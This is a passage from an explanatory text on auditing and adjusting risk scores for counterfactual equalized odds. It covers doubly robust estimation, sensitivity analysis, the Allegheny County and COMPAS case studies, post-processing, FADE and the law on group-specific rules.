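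The second and third assumptions can conflict. Mishler and colleagues note that the assumption of no hidden confounding is more plausible when decisions depend largely on the score, because the analyst knows the score. But if clinicians treat every flagged patient, the records contain no flagged patients whose outcomes without treatment were observed. The section on clinical audits discusses this problem.

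### Two models and one formula

The method uses two models. The first estimates untreated risk, and the analyst fits it only to people who went untreated:

μ₀ = P(Y = 1 | D = 0, A, X, S)

The second estimates the chance of treatment, known as the *propensity score*, and the analyst fits it to everyone:

π = P(D = 1 | A, X, S)

Either model would be enough if it were right. An analyst could use the first to predict each person's untreated risk and calculate the error rates from those predictions. The analyst could instead use the second, keeping only the untreated people and counting each one 1/(1 − π) times. If patients of a certain kind had a 25% chance of going untreated, each untreated one would count as four.

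The *doubly robust estimator* combines the two. It gives each person a value

φ = μ₀ + (1 − D)/(1 − π) × (Y − μ₀)

For a treated person, 1 − D is zero, so φ is the predicted untreated risk. For an untreated person, the second term adds the recorded outcome minus the predicted risk, scaled up by the same weight as before. If the model underestimates risk for a certain kind of patient, untreated patients of that kind will be harmed more often than predicted, and their scaled-up errors will correct the total for treated and untreated patients together.

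The error rates for a group then come from the values of φ in place of the missing outcomes, with each sum taken over the group's members:

cFNR(a) = Σ(1 − S)φ / Σφ

cFPR(a) = ΣS(1 − φ) / Σ(1 − φ)

The denominator of the first formula estimates how many members of the group would come to harm without treatment, and the numerator estimates how many of them the flag misses. The second formula does the same for people who would not come to harm.

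Analysts should not fit the models and compute φ on the same people. A flexible model, such as a large collection of decision trees, fits the outcomes it was trained on too closely. Its errors for those people are too small, so the second term of φ corrects too little. Mishler and colleagues therefore recommend the following steps, which statisticians call *cross-fitting*.

1. Split the records at random into two folds.
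2. Fit both models on the first fold.
3. Use those models to compute φ and the error rates on the second fold.
4. Swap the folds, repeat, and average the two sets of results, so that no records go to waste.

### An example by hand

In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 patients each contain 600 mild cases and 400 severe ones. Without treatment, 10% of the mild cases and 60% of the severe ones would come to harm. Among treated patients, those rates were 5% and 10%. The flag marks exactly the severe cases. Clinicians treated many more of the severe cases in group A than in group B.

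| | A, mild | A, severe | B, mild | B, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Treated and harmed | 5 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Untreated | 500 | 100 | 500 | 300 |
| Untreated and harmed | 50 | 60 | 50 | 180 |

Take the severe cases in group A. Among the 100 who went untreated, 60 came to harm, so μ₀ is 0.6. Clinicians treated 300 of the 400, so π is 0.75 and the weight 1/(1 − π) is 4. The values of φ are:

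- 0.6 for each of the 300 treated patients
- 0.6 + 4 × (1 − 0.6) = 2.2 for each of the 60 untreated patients who came to harm
- 0.6 + 4 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.8 for each of the 40 untreated patients who did not

Values such as 2.2 and −1.8 make no sense as one patient's risk, but the total over the 400 severe cases, 180 + 132 − 72 = 240, estimates how many would have come to harm untreated. The same calculation gives 60 of the 600 mild cases. The flag catches 240 of the 300 patients in need, a counterfactual true positive rate of 0.80. It also flags 160 of the 700 patients not in need, a counterfactual false positive rate of 0.23. Group B has different treatment rates but the same totals, so both rates are equal across the groups and the flag satisfies counterfactual equalized odds.

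Two simpler methods give the wrong answer.

| Method | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, everyone | 90/145 = 0.62 | 190/245 = 0.78 |
| Recorded outcomes, untreated patients only | 60/110 = 0.55 | 180/230 = 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | 240/300 = 0.80 | 240/300 = 0.80 |

The first method counts rescued patients as if they had never been in danger. The second avoids this by including only untreated patients, for whom Y equals Y⁰. Coston and colleagues describe it as standard practice for evaluating scores of this kind. Here it does even worse than the first, making an even-handed flag look biased by 24 percentage points. The flag misses every mild patient who comes to harm, and mild patients are overrepresented among the untreated in group A because clinicians treated most of that group's severe cases.

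The example also shows why the estimator is called doubly robust. Suppose that the risk model wrongly puts the untreated risk of severe cases in group A at 40%, that the treatment model wrongly puts their chance of treatment at 50%, or that both errors occur.

| Models for severe cases in A | Estimated number harmed if untreated |
|---|---|
| Both right | 240 |
| Risk model wrong, treatment model right | 240 |
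| Risk model right, treatment model wrong | 240 |
| Both wrong | 200 |
| Wrong risk model used alone | 160 |

The estimate is correct if either the risk model or the weights are correct, because its error is the product of their errors. When both are wrong, as here, the risk model's error of 0.2 across 400 patients would alone put the estimate off by 80 patients. The weights still correct half of that, so the estimate is off by 40 (400 × 0.2 × 0.5).

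The product of the two models' errors matters for large datasets too, because the errors of flexible machine learning models shrink slowly as records accumulate. If each model's typical error is around 0.1 with 10,000 records, the product is around 0.01, which is about the size of the chance error in a simple average of 10,000 observations. Mishler and colleagues prove that when the product shrinks fast enough, the usual confidence intervals are valid. An analyst who relied only on a risk model whose error shrinks slowly would not have this guarantee.

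Wastvedt and colleagues use weighting alone as their main method rather than the doubly robust estimator, partly because clinicians often decide on treatment from well-known combinations of variables, while outcomes depend on complex biology that is hard to model. The doubly robust estimate can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In a small group, a few large values of φ among unflagged patients can push the estimated false positive rate above 1.

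### Intervals and small groups

The standard error of an estimated error rate is calculated from the spread of individual patients' contributions to it. In the example, the 95% interval for the counterfactual false positive rate is about 0.23 ± 0.05 in group A and 0.23 ± 0.03 in group B. Both groups have 1,000 patients, but the interval is wider in group A because only 100 untreated severe cases represent 400, so each one's outcome counts for more. The interval for the difference between the groups extends about 6 percentage points either side of the estimate. An auditor with a tolerance of 5 points could not confirm that this flag meets it, even though the true gap is zero.

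Any small enough audit will find no significant gap, so finding none doesn't justify passing the flag. Wastvedt and colleagues propose a test that assumes the score's unfairness exceeds the tolerance unless the data provide strong enough evidence that it doesn't. They also warn against using the standard bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, for summaries such as the average absolute gap. An absolute gap can't fall below zero, so the standard bootstrap gives wrong intervals when the score is nearly fair. They use a version with smaller resamples instead.

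Even a large group can have too few usable records. When a false positive rate is estimated by weighting, the numerator includes only the group's members who were flagged, went untreated and stayed well. The COVID-19 audit had 3,519 patients, but 79% were white. After dividing them by age and race, Wastvedt and colleagues had too few younger Black patients in the relevant category to calculate an interval for the share of patients in need whom the score missed. They also had to combine everyone who was neither white nor Black into one group, and later said this group was of little use because it mixed patients with very different experiences.

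To study smaller groups, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, start from the error rate for all patients, which is easier to estimate, and adjust it for each group:

cFPR(a) = cFPR × P(A = a | Y⁰ = 0, S = 1) / P(A = a | Y⁰ = 0)

If a group makes up 3% of the patients who would be fine untreated but 6% of the false positives, its false positive rate is twice the overall rate. The researchers estimate these shares with models fitted across groups. To learn how group membership relates to the other variables, they can also use data from other patients in the same health system who have no risk score or outcome on file. In simulations with 200 patients, the older estimators sometimes failed to produce an estimate, while the new ones always produced one.

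This approach also assumes that, once the recorded variables are known, group membership tells us nothing more about untreated risk. The researchers report that their estimates held up in simulations that violated this assumption. The main concern, though, is the violation on the ward in the previous section, where doctors wrote down fewer of women's symptoms. Women there would be sicker than men with the same chart, so an audit that used men's outcomes to estimate women's risk would undercount the women in need whom the flag misses.

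### When treated patients were sicker than their charts show

All of these estimates fail if clinicians acted on something not recorded in the chart. Suppose that clinicians in the worked example tended to treat the severe patients who looked worst, so the treated severe patients would have had an 80% risk without treatment, not 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated severe cases who would be harmed untreated | 240 of 300 | 80 of 100 |
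| Untreated severe cases who were harmed | 60 of 100 | 180 of 300 |
| Severe cases who would be fine untreated (false positives) | 100 | 140 |
| All patients who would be fine untreated | 640 | 680 |
| True counterfactual false positive rate | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Estimated rate | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The flag no longer has equal error rates, but the doubly robust estimate is unchanged because the records are the same as before. Getting both the treatment model and the outcome model right doesn't help, because they use only the information in the chart. The estimate is further off in group A, where clinicians treated more of the severe cases, so more of the outcomes without treatment have to be inferred.

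A *sensitivity analysis* asks how strong the hidden confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed one for risk scores. Adapted to this setting, it assumes that

Γ_low × μ₀ ≤ P(Y⁰ = 1 | D = 1, A, X, S) ≤ Γ_high × μ₀

The middle term is the risk that treated people would have faced without treatment, which nobody can observe. Setting both limits to 1 restores the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. If Γ_low is 1 and Γ_high is 1.33, treated people may have been up to a third more likely to come to harm without treatment than untreated people with the same records, but not less likely. The analyst then finds the lowest and highest error rates that fit both the data and these limits.

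| Assumption about treated patients in the example | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| Same untreated risk as similar untreated patients | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Up to a third higher | 0.16 to 0.23 | 0.21 to 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.18 to 0.33 |

With no limit, the data barely narrow down the error rate in either group. With the middle assumption, the rate in group A could be anywhere from 7 points lower than in group B to 2 points higher. Ignoring sampling error, that range is narrow enough to pass the flag at a tolerance of 10 points, but not at 5. The auditor can also calculate the weakest assumption that guarantees the flag meets the 5-point tolerance, which is that treated patients' untreated risk was at most about 1.23 times that of similar untreated patients. Clinicians who know the ward can then judge whether that is believable. *Vector incremental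 treatment effects* (2026), a statistics paper, proposes a similar summary called the "robustness value", which is the Γ at which the range for an estimated effect first includes zero.

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank could see whether an applicant defaulted only if it had funded the loan, as it did for about a third of applications, so the unfunded applicants, who were rejected or turned the loan down, correspond to treated patients. One measure of the score's accuracy was the *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.637 if there was no hidden confounding. If the unfunded applicants could have been up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar funded ones, it was between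 0.575 and 0.705.

The score also had a larger average squared error for applicants with below-median incomes (0.169, against 0.136 for the rest). That gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. This finding is fairly robust, but it concerns a different measure from equalized odds. The researchers found almost no initial difference between the income groups in true and false positive rates across thresholds, and with Γ_high at only 1.25, the ranges for the two groups overlapped almost completely.

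### Where the limits come from

The audit's conclusions now depend on the limit assumed for hidden confounding, which past records can't supply. A randomized trial helps only partly, because it can reveal a flawed audit more easily than it can confirm a sound one. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves that comparing records with trial data can show that hidden confounding has at least a certain strength, but can't put a useful upper limit on it without further assumptions.

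When cases are assigned to decision makers at random, the assignment provides further evidence, and Rambachan and colleagues show how to use it. Suppose a hotline assigns calls at random, and one screener investigates only 20% of the calls she receives. The untreated outcomes of her other calls are known. Because her calls resemble everyone else's, the uncertainty for all calls shrinks to what the unknown 20% could add. An analyst can also use a related outcome that is on record for everyone, such as default on a credit card in place of default on the loan. This requires assuming that the substitute matches the real outcome as often for people whose real outcome is missing as for people whose real outcome is known.

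Records from before a treatment existed are especially useful, because everyone in them went untreated. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam, et al., 2024) uses them to study whether people who would come to harm without treatment are equally likely to receive it in each group, a criterion closely related to counterfactual equalized odds. Suppose older records show that 90 of 100 patients would die without a drug, and doctors gave it to 50 of the 100. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived without it, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 who needed the drug received it. Their treatment rate was therefore between 44% and 56%, however the doctors chose whom to treat. Calculating this range separately for each set of patients with similar records, then averaging, narrows it further.

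The researchers applied the method to the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid, using US records from 76 data centers. The bounds were useless without a limit on confounding, because doctors prescribed the drug to far more patients than would have died without it. So the researchers assumed that, among patients with the same records, those who would die without the drug were between 1/γ and γ times as likely to receive it as those who would survive. For any γ up to 1.11, Black patients who would die untreated were less likely to receive Paxlovid than white patients who would die untreated. They were also less likely to receive it than Asian patients who would die untreated, for any γ up to 1.21.

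To judge whether those values are large, Byun and colleagues hid a known variable, diabetes, and measured how much it affected prescribing. Its γ was 1.09. They conclude that only a hidden factor more influential than diabetes could explain the disparity. For Black and white patients, though, the factor would need to be only slightly more influential, and one variable is a poor guide to the influence of everything a doctor might notice. The hidden confounding in the worked example, which moved the false positive rates by only a few points, amounts to a γ of 1.33 for severe cases in group A and 2.15 in group B. The method also assumes that similar patients had the same risk of death before and after the drug arrived, which is doubtful for COVID-19 unless the records capture vaccination and changes in the virus.

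If such records contain the score's inputs, an auditor could use them more directly by running the score on them and comparing its predictions with the recorded outcomes, all of which occurred without treatment. This audit doesn't need a model of who gets treated, but it still depends on patients and their risks having stayed much the same.

Bounds are tighter when a new flag is compared directly with existing decisions. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that some of the uncertainty affects both equally and cancels. In group A, the flag and the clinicians both selected the 300 treated severe cases, so both correctly selected the same number of patients in need, whatever that number is. With no limit on confounding, the flag's true positive rate could be anywhere from 29% to 88%, and the clinicians'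 from 0% to 78%. Subtracting one range from the other means the flag could be anywhere from 50 points worse to 88 points better. Comparing the two directly narrows this to between 19 points worse and 55 points better. This method doesn't help compare error rates between groups A and B, because no patient belongs to both.

Researchers also use bounds for the attribute-based definitions in the previous section. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates ranges for such measures on the COMPAS data when the causal model doesn't determine a single value.

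### The Allegheny County evaluation

Coston and colleagues tested their method on more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County. They trained one model on the recorded outcomes of all calls, as is done for most risk scores. They trained a second model only on calls that the agency had not investigated, so it predicted the chance of a new referral within six months if nobody investigated. They then compared the models in three ways.

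| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | The recorded-outcome model looks better |
| Uninvestigated calls only | The two look about equally good |
| Doubly robust | The untreated-risk model looks better |

The first and last evaluations rank the models in opposite orders, so which model an agency adopts could depend on which evaluation it uses. According to the doubly robust results, the recorded-outcome model underestimated the risk of a new referral, especially on calls that the agency had investigated. Training on outcomes that treatment has improved usually has this effect. The second evaluation did not detect it because the investigated calls were left out.

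The evaluations also disagreed about race. Against recorded outcomes, the untreated-risk model seemed to be poorly calibrated by race. The researchers attribute this to the agency's having investigated Black families more often, which reduced their recorded rate of new referrals. The doubly robust evaluation found the model well calibrated for both Black and white families, and found that the recorded-outcome model underestimated risk for both. Good calibration doesn't establish that the model's error rates were equal. (The next section covers a test on Allegheny calls of adjusting a score to equalize them.)

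In the simulation described earlier, where the untreated outcomes were known, the doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth. But the researchers had built the simulation without hidden confounding. For the hotline, they argue that the records include most of the information call screeners use, such as the type of allegation and the screeners' ratings of risk and danger. Most agencies have less complete records. Still, a screener may react to a caller's hesitation or tone of voice without changing a rating, so the records would miss it.

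If investigated and uninvestigated families differed in hidden ways that affect the outcome, the evaluation would unfairly favor the untreated-risk model. For an investigated call, the doubly robust formula replaces the missing outcome with that same model's prediction, and it uses only uninvestigated calls to make corrections. The hidden differences would therefore distort the model and the test of it in the same direction.

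### Checking the models against social workers

Because the true untreated outcomes were unavailable, Coston and colleagues compared the models' scores with social workers' later decisions. After a call, social workers decide whether to investigate, then whether to offer the family services, and finally whether to place the child outside the home. If social workers judge risk competently, families who reach the later stages should have higher scores. The untreated-risk model's scores followed this order. The recorded-outcome model, however, gave more high scores to uninvestigated families than to any other group.

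The difference was large for the most serious cases, those that ended in a placement. The agency was investigating about half of all calls. If it had investigated the half with the highest scores, the untreated-risk model would have identified 73% of the calls that ended in a placement, compared with roughly 50% for the recorded-outcome model, the same as choosing calls at random. For predicting placement among investigated families, the untreated-risk model had an AUROC of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.63), which is better than guessing but far from accurate. The recorded-outcome model had an AUROC of 0.48 (0.46 to 0.49), slightly worse than guessing.

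These results are good evidence against the recorded-outcome model, since it is hard to see why a useful measure of danger would rank the children whom social workers removed no higher than other children. They support the counterfactual model only indirectly, because a placement is a decision that follows an investigation, whereas Y⁰ is what would have happened without one. Coston and colleagues argue that the same factors may drive both kinds of risk, which is plausible but untested. Social workers also see many of the records that the model uses, so its scores could match their decisions because both reflect the same mistake. If workers are too quick to remove children from Black families, a model with the same bias will seem more accurate because its scores match their decisions. The 73% is also calculated across all families, so the rate could be much lower in one group.

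## Adjusting a score to meet the criterion

If an audit shows that a flag's counterfactual error rates differ between groups, an agency can build a new score or change the outputs of the old one. Changing the outputs, called post-processing, is often more practical because many agencies use proprietary scores they cannot retrain. Mishler and colleagues developed a post-processing method for counterfactual equalized odds by adapting Hardt and colleagues' method for ordinary equalized odds.

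### Four probabilities and a linear program

The method replaces the old flag S with a new one that depends only on S, the person's group and chance. For each group a and old flag s, the designer sets θ(a, s), the probability that the new flag is high risk. With two groups and two flag values, there are four such probabilities. If θ(a, 0) is 0 and θ(a, 1) is 1 in both groups, the new flag is the same as the old one. If θ(a, 0) is 0.2, the method randomly picks one in five people flagged low risk in group a and flags them as high risk instead.

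The new error rates follow from the old ones:

new cFPR(a) = θ(a, 0) × (1 − cFPR(a)) + θ(a, 1) × cFPR(a)

new cFNR(a) = (1 − θ(a, 0)) × cFNR(a) + (1 − θ(a, 1)) × (1 − cFNR(a))

The first formula covers people who would be fine untreated. They become false positives if they were not flagged before and are randomly switched to flagged, or if they were already flagged and are not switched. The second formula covers the corresponding errors for people who would come to harm untreated.

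Each θ enters these formulas multiplied by a fixed number, so choosing the best four is a *linear program*, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. The program finds the values between 0 and 1 that minimize

w⁺ × P(Y⁰ = 0, new flag = 1) + w⁻ × P(Y⁰ = 1, new flag = 0)

while keeping the gap in false positive rates within ε⁺ and the gap in false negative rates within ε⁻. The weights w⁺ and w⁻ express how bad a false alarm and a missed case are, and the designer chooses them along with the two tolerances. The old flag's error rates come from the doubly robust estimates described in the previous section.

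Because those inputs are estimates, the program's answer may not be the best one, and it may break the true tolerances. Mishler and colleagues prove that as records accumulate, the new flag's error approaches that of the best possible adjusted flag, and any excess gap between the groups approaches zero. Both happen at the same rate as the inputs approach their true values. In the favorable case, quadrupling the number of records halves the likely shortfall. The proof relies on the same three assumptions as the estimates, including no unmeasured confounding, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular flag will stay within its tolerances.

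Once the analyst has found the four probabilities, a hospital or court can apply them knowing only a person's group and old flag. The analyst needs the detailed records that make the estimates credible only to set up the program.

### The COMPAS example by hand

Mishler and colleagues illustrated the method on COMPAS, using records of 5,278 defendants (3,175 Black and 2,103 white) from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or above as high risk. Treatment is detention before trial, so Y⁰ is whether a defendant would reoffend within two years if released. They weighted both kinds of error equally and set both tolerances to 0.05. They found the probabilities on a random half of the records and tested them on the other half.

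The program returned values of 0 for Black defendants flagged as low-risk and 0.91 for those flagged as high-risk. The corresponding values for white defendants were 0.23 and 1.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk flags changed to high risk | 0% | 23% |
| High-risk flags changed to low risk | 9% | 0% |
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 0.43 → 0.39 | 0.24 → 0.42 |
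| Counterfactual false negative rate | 0.30 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.41 |

We can check these rates by hand. Among 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend, COMPAS marks 43 as high risk. Changing 9% of those to low risk removes about 4, which leaves 39. Among 100 white defendants who would not reoffend, COMPAS marks 24 as high risk. Changing 23% of the other 76 to high risk adds about 17, for a total of 41. The published figure is 42, and rounding can account for the difference.

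The adjustment changes the false negatives in the same way. COMPAS misses 30 of every 100 Black defendants who would reoffend, and the adjustment misses about 6 more. COMPAS misses 53 of every 100 white defendants who would reoffend, and the adjustment identifies about 12 of those by chance.

The gap in false positive rates therefore falls from 19 points to 3, and the gap in false negative rates from 23 points to 5. (These figures come from the group rates because the paper's table appears to swap the two gaps' labels.) The adjustment changes the flag for 9% of defendants, or about 475 of 5,278. The share of defendants classified incorrectly rises from 36% to 39%.

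The estimated gaps meet the tolerance, but their 95% intervals extend to 10 points for false positives and 12 for false negatives. Even if every assumption held, the test would not establish that the true gaps are below 5 points. Requiring exact equality changed just under 20% of the flags and raised the error to about 40%.

Most of the improvement in equality came from making the flag harsher on white defendants. Black defendants who would not reoffend gained only 4 points, while white defendants who would not reoffend became much more likely to receive a high-risk flag. (The section on costs considers whether such a trade is worthwhile.)

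Random changes also cannot make a flag better at distinguishing would-be reoffenders from other defendants. One measure of this ability is the share of would-be reoffenders it marks minus the share of other defendants it marks. By the two formulas, the adjustment multiplies this difference by θ(a, 1) − θ(a, 0), which shrinks it to 91% of its original size for Black defendants and 77% for white defendants.

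The data are also too weak to support conclusions about COMPAS itself, as Mishler and colleagues acknowledge. The records don't show whom the court released before trial, so the researchers treated anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released. That rule classifies 3,645 defendants as released and 1,633 as detained. But a defendant who took four days to raise bail counts as detained, even though that person then had almost the full two years to reoffend. The researchers call the cutoff "somewhat arbitrary."

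The only variables available to adjust for differences between released and detained defendants were sex, age group, number of prior crimes, and whether the charge was a misdemeanor or felony. These leave out much of what a judge may hear at a bail hearing. The example is good evidence that the program works as intended, but it doesn't reliably show how many Black and white defendants COMPAS wrongly flagged.

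### Flagging everyone or no one

The COMPAS example weighted the two errors equally, which few agencies would want to do. When the weights differ enough, the program gives a useless answer.

The imaginary ward from the first section shows why. Its flag already satisfies counterfactual equalized odds exactly. It leaves 1,052 patients unflagged, of whom 80 would deteriorate untreated and 972 would not. Because the program uses only the group and the old flag, it can't pick out the sicker patients among the 1,052. Flagging all of them would catch the 80 but add 972 false alarms. So if a missed patient counts as more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, the program flags everyone on the ward. The flagged patients include 240 who would deteriorate and 108 who would not. So if a false alarm counts as more than about 2.2 times as bad as a missed patient, the program flags nobody.

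Flagging everyone and flagging no one both satisfy the criterion exactly. Flagging everyone gives every group a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero, and flagging no one gives the reverse.

Mishler and colleagues found this behavior at much milder weights in the Allegheny County hotline data. They trained a model on calls that the agency had not investigated and flagged the riskiest 25%. The flag was already nearly fair. False positive rates for Black and white families differed by about 2 points and false negative rates by about 9, so the researchers set the tolerances at 1 point so the program would have something to correct. The program flagged almost no calls when they weighted false positives more than 1.5 times as heavily as false negatives, and every call when they weighted false negatives more than twice as heavily as false positives. Between those limits,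 it returned a flag nearly identical to the original.

Many people would say that missing a child in danger is more than twice as bad as a needless investigation. If the people running a hotline agree, the adjusted flag would not help them choose which calls to investigate. A designer could instead lower the threshold on the underlying score, which would add the riskiest unflagged calls first. But an agency that receives only a yes-or-no label from a vendor can't do this.

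Even with equal weights, the adjustment can make a flag much less accurate. In a simulation, Mishler and colleagues started with the most accurate flag possible, which had gaps of about 23 points in false positive rates and 40 points in false negative rates. Requiring exact equality raised the error from 24% to 34%, an increase of over 40% in mistakes, though they describe the loss of performance as never substantial. The loss was smaller when larger gaps were allowed, and narrowing the gap in false positives reduced performance less than narrowing the gap in false negatives.

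### Training a fairer score from the start

Mishler and colleagues concluded from the Allegheny result that designers should build fairness into the training when no score exists yet. *FADE* (Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) proposes a way to do this, called "fair double ensemble learning," which combines several scores into one.

1. Gather the building blocks. These can include an existing score such as COMPAS and new models trained on untreated people.
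2. Give each building block a weight and add the weighted scores together to get a combined score f.
3. Choose the weights that minimize the average of (f − φ)² plus λ⁺ × (false positive gap)² plus λ⁻ × (false negative gap)². Here φ is the doubly robust stand-in for the missing untreated outcome.
4. Repeat with many values of the penalties λ⁺ and λ⁻, test every resulting score on separate records, and pick one.

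Larger penalties push the gaps toward zero but reduce accuracy. A direct formula gives the best weights for each pair of penalties, so the search is fast. Mishler and Kennedy also added a penalty for unequal average scores. Computing and testing 1,331 combinations of the three penalties took less than 10 seconds on a laptop from 2013. A designer can therefore see the available trade-offs before choosing, rather than fixing a tolerance in advance. A designer with a firm limit can instead choose the most accurate combination within a set gap, or the fairest combination within a set error.

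FADE avoids two drawbacks of the flips. Its combined score uses detailed information about each person, so it can move a threshold toward the people at highest risk instead of choosing among unflagged people at random. It also gives people with the same inputs the same score. The combined score uses race or sex only if one of its building blocks does.

In a simulation with known untreated outcomes, the most accurate combination had a mean squared error of 0.07, with gaps of 0.10 in false positives and 0.08 in false negatives. Another combination cut those gaps to 0.01 and 0.02, with an error that still rounded to 0.07. But the simulation was an easy case because outcomes were highly predictable and even the best possible score had small gaps.

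On COMPAS, Mishler and Kennedy used only age and prior arrests to train the new models.

| Score | Mean squared error | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Most accurate combination, no penalty | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression alone | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| The same score for everyone | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With penalties, FADE brought each gap to zero with what the researchers call a minimal increase in error. Nearly all of its 1,331 scores had lower error than COMPAS and were fairer.

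The last two rows of the table make this less impressive. An ordinary logistic regression, trained without any fairness penalty, already had much smaller gaps than COMPAS, so much of the gain came from replacing COMPAS rather than from the penalties. Giving everyone the same score, which conveys no information, has an error of only 0.26, just 0.04 more than the best score. A rise in error of 0.01 would therefore remove a quarter of the best score's advantage.

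However, FADE equalizes only the *generalized* error rates (average scores), which can match even when flags made from the scores have very different error rates. A designer who applies a threshold to a FADE score must therefore check the resulting flag, which may not meet the criterion. Mishler and Kennedy suggest computing the error rates of many such flags and choosing one that does. In a test that used census records to predict income, with ordinary recorded outcomes, they found a flag whose error rates matched for men and women to two decimal places. Its error was 24%, compared with 21% and 22% for two existing methods that left small gaps between the sexes.

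The same paper also describes a 2021 method by Coston and others that looks for the least unfair model among those that reach a set level of accuracy. It can handle outcomes that are missing for some people, as untreated outcomes are. But its result is a random choice among several models, which brings back some of the arbitrariness that FADE removes.

### Similar people, different odds

Under the adjustment to COMPAS, two white defendants can have the same record and the same low score, yet only one gets a high-risk flag. Among defendants of the same race and original risk label, the score also doesn't affect the chance that the label changes. A white defendant with a score of 1 is as likely to move up to high risk as one with a score of 4, and a Black defendant with a score of 10 is as likely to move down as one with a score of 5.

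Using the full score reduces this problem but does not remove it. Lowering the threshold for a group flags more of the people who would come to harm, but also more of those who would not. Plotting these two rates at every threshold gives each group its own curve. Equalized odds requires every group to reach the same point, but two groups' curves may not cross anywhere useful, and three or more curves rarely meet at a single point. The method of Hardt and colleagues therefore sets two thresholds for a group and flags people who score between them at random, with a fixed probability. This makes points below the curve possible, so all groups can reach the same point, including the group for which the score predicts harm least well.

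*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method can have strange consequences when applied to US credit scores and recorded repayments. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, though only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could have at any score.

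Small and colleagues replace the fixed probability with a curve that rises smoothly from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. Higher scores then always bring better odds, and a tiny change in score no longer causes a jump. On the credit data, the curves changed accuracy by no more than 0.016 percentage points and left the error rates almost exactly equal. They are a clear improvement on fixed probabilities wherever the designer has the full score. Small and colleagues tested them against recorded outcomes, so a designer who wants counterfactual equalized odds would have to fit the curves to estimates of untreated outcomes instead.

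The smoother curves still leave some decisions to chance, and they still differ by group. How much the chance matters depends on the consequences of being flagged. Schools often use lotteries to allocate scarce places, and few people would object to one for tutoring among pupils with similar needs. Using a random number to decide whether to tell a judge that a defendant is dangerous is much harder to justify. For decisions like bail, a designer should prefer a method without randomness, even if it leaves a somewhat larger gap.

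### The legality of group-specific rules

The flips require someone to look up a person's group before deciding which flag to give. If the groups are races or sexes, this may be illegal, whatever the designer's purpose.

In the United States, the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment applies to state courts, public hospitals and child welfare agencies. Under Supreme Court precedent, a government rule that treats people differently by race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Court applied this test in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) and struck down two universities' use of race in admissions. A table that gives Black and white defendants different flip probabilities explicitly treats them differently by race, so a court would have to apply the same test, and the table would probably fail.

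Courts apply a less demanding test to rules based on sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a due process challenge to the use of sex in COMPAS, reasoning that including sex made the score more accurate. A designer whose flips make a flag less accurate couldn't rely on that reasoning.

Other statutes apply to private organizations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex, and the regulation that implements it bars them from considering either in a credit decision, with narrow exceptions. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under that section required hospitals to identify decision tools that use such traits and reduce the risk that the tools discriminate, but did not ban the traits as inputs.

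Employment law addresses score adjustment most directly. For years, the US Employment Service ranked job seekers on an aptitude test against others of their own racial or ethnic group. A committee of the National Academies recommended in 1989 that some adjustment by group continue, but Congress banned it in 1991. The employment discrimination section of the U.S. Code (1995) lets employers act on professionally developed ability tests that they don't use to discriminate, but forbids them to adjust scores or set different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers hiring and promotion, not medicine or bail, but the adjustment it prohibits is very close to the one that Mishler and colleagues propose.

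Legal pressure to correct unequal error rates is also weakening. America First Policy Institute's *Restoring Equal Treatment Under the Law*, which supports the change, describes how the Trump administration is limiting disparate impact claims, which challenge practices for their unequal effects, in education and employment. These limits give organizations less reason to equalize error rates and do nothing to permit group-specific rules.

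EU law has no single rule on the subject. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits treating a person less favorably because of racial or ethnic origin in employment, education, health care, social protection, and access to goods and services. It allows governments to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to race, so a group-specific threshold might be lawful if national law provided for it. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not keep charging men and women different premiums, even though the premiums reflected real differences in risk.

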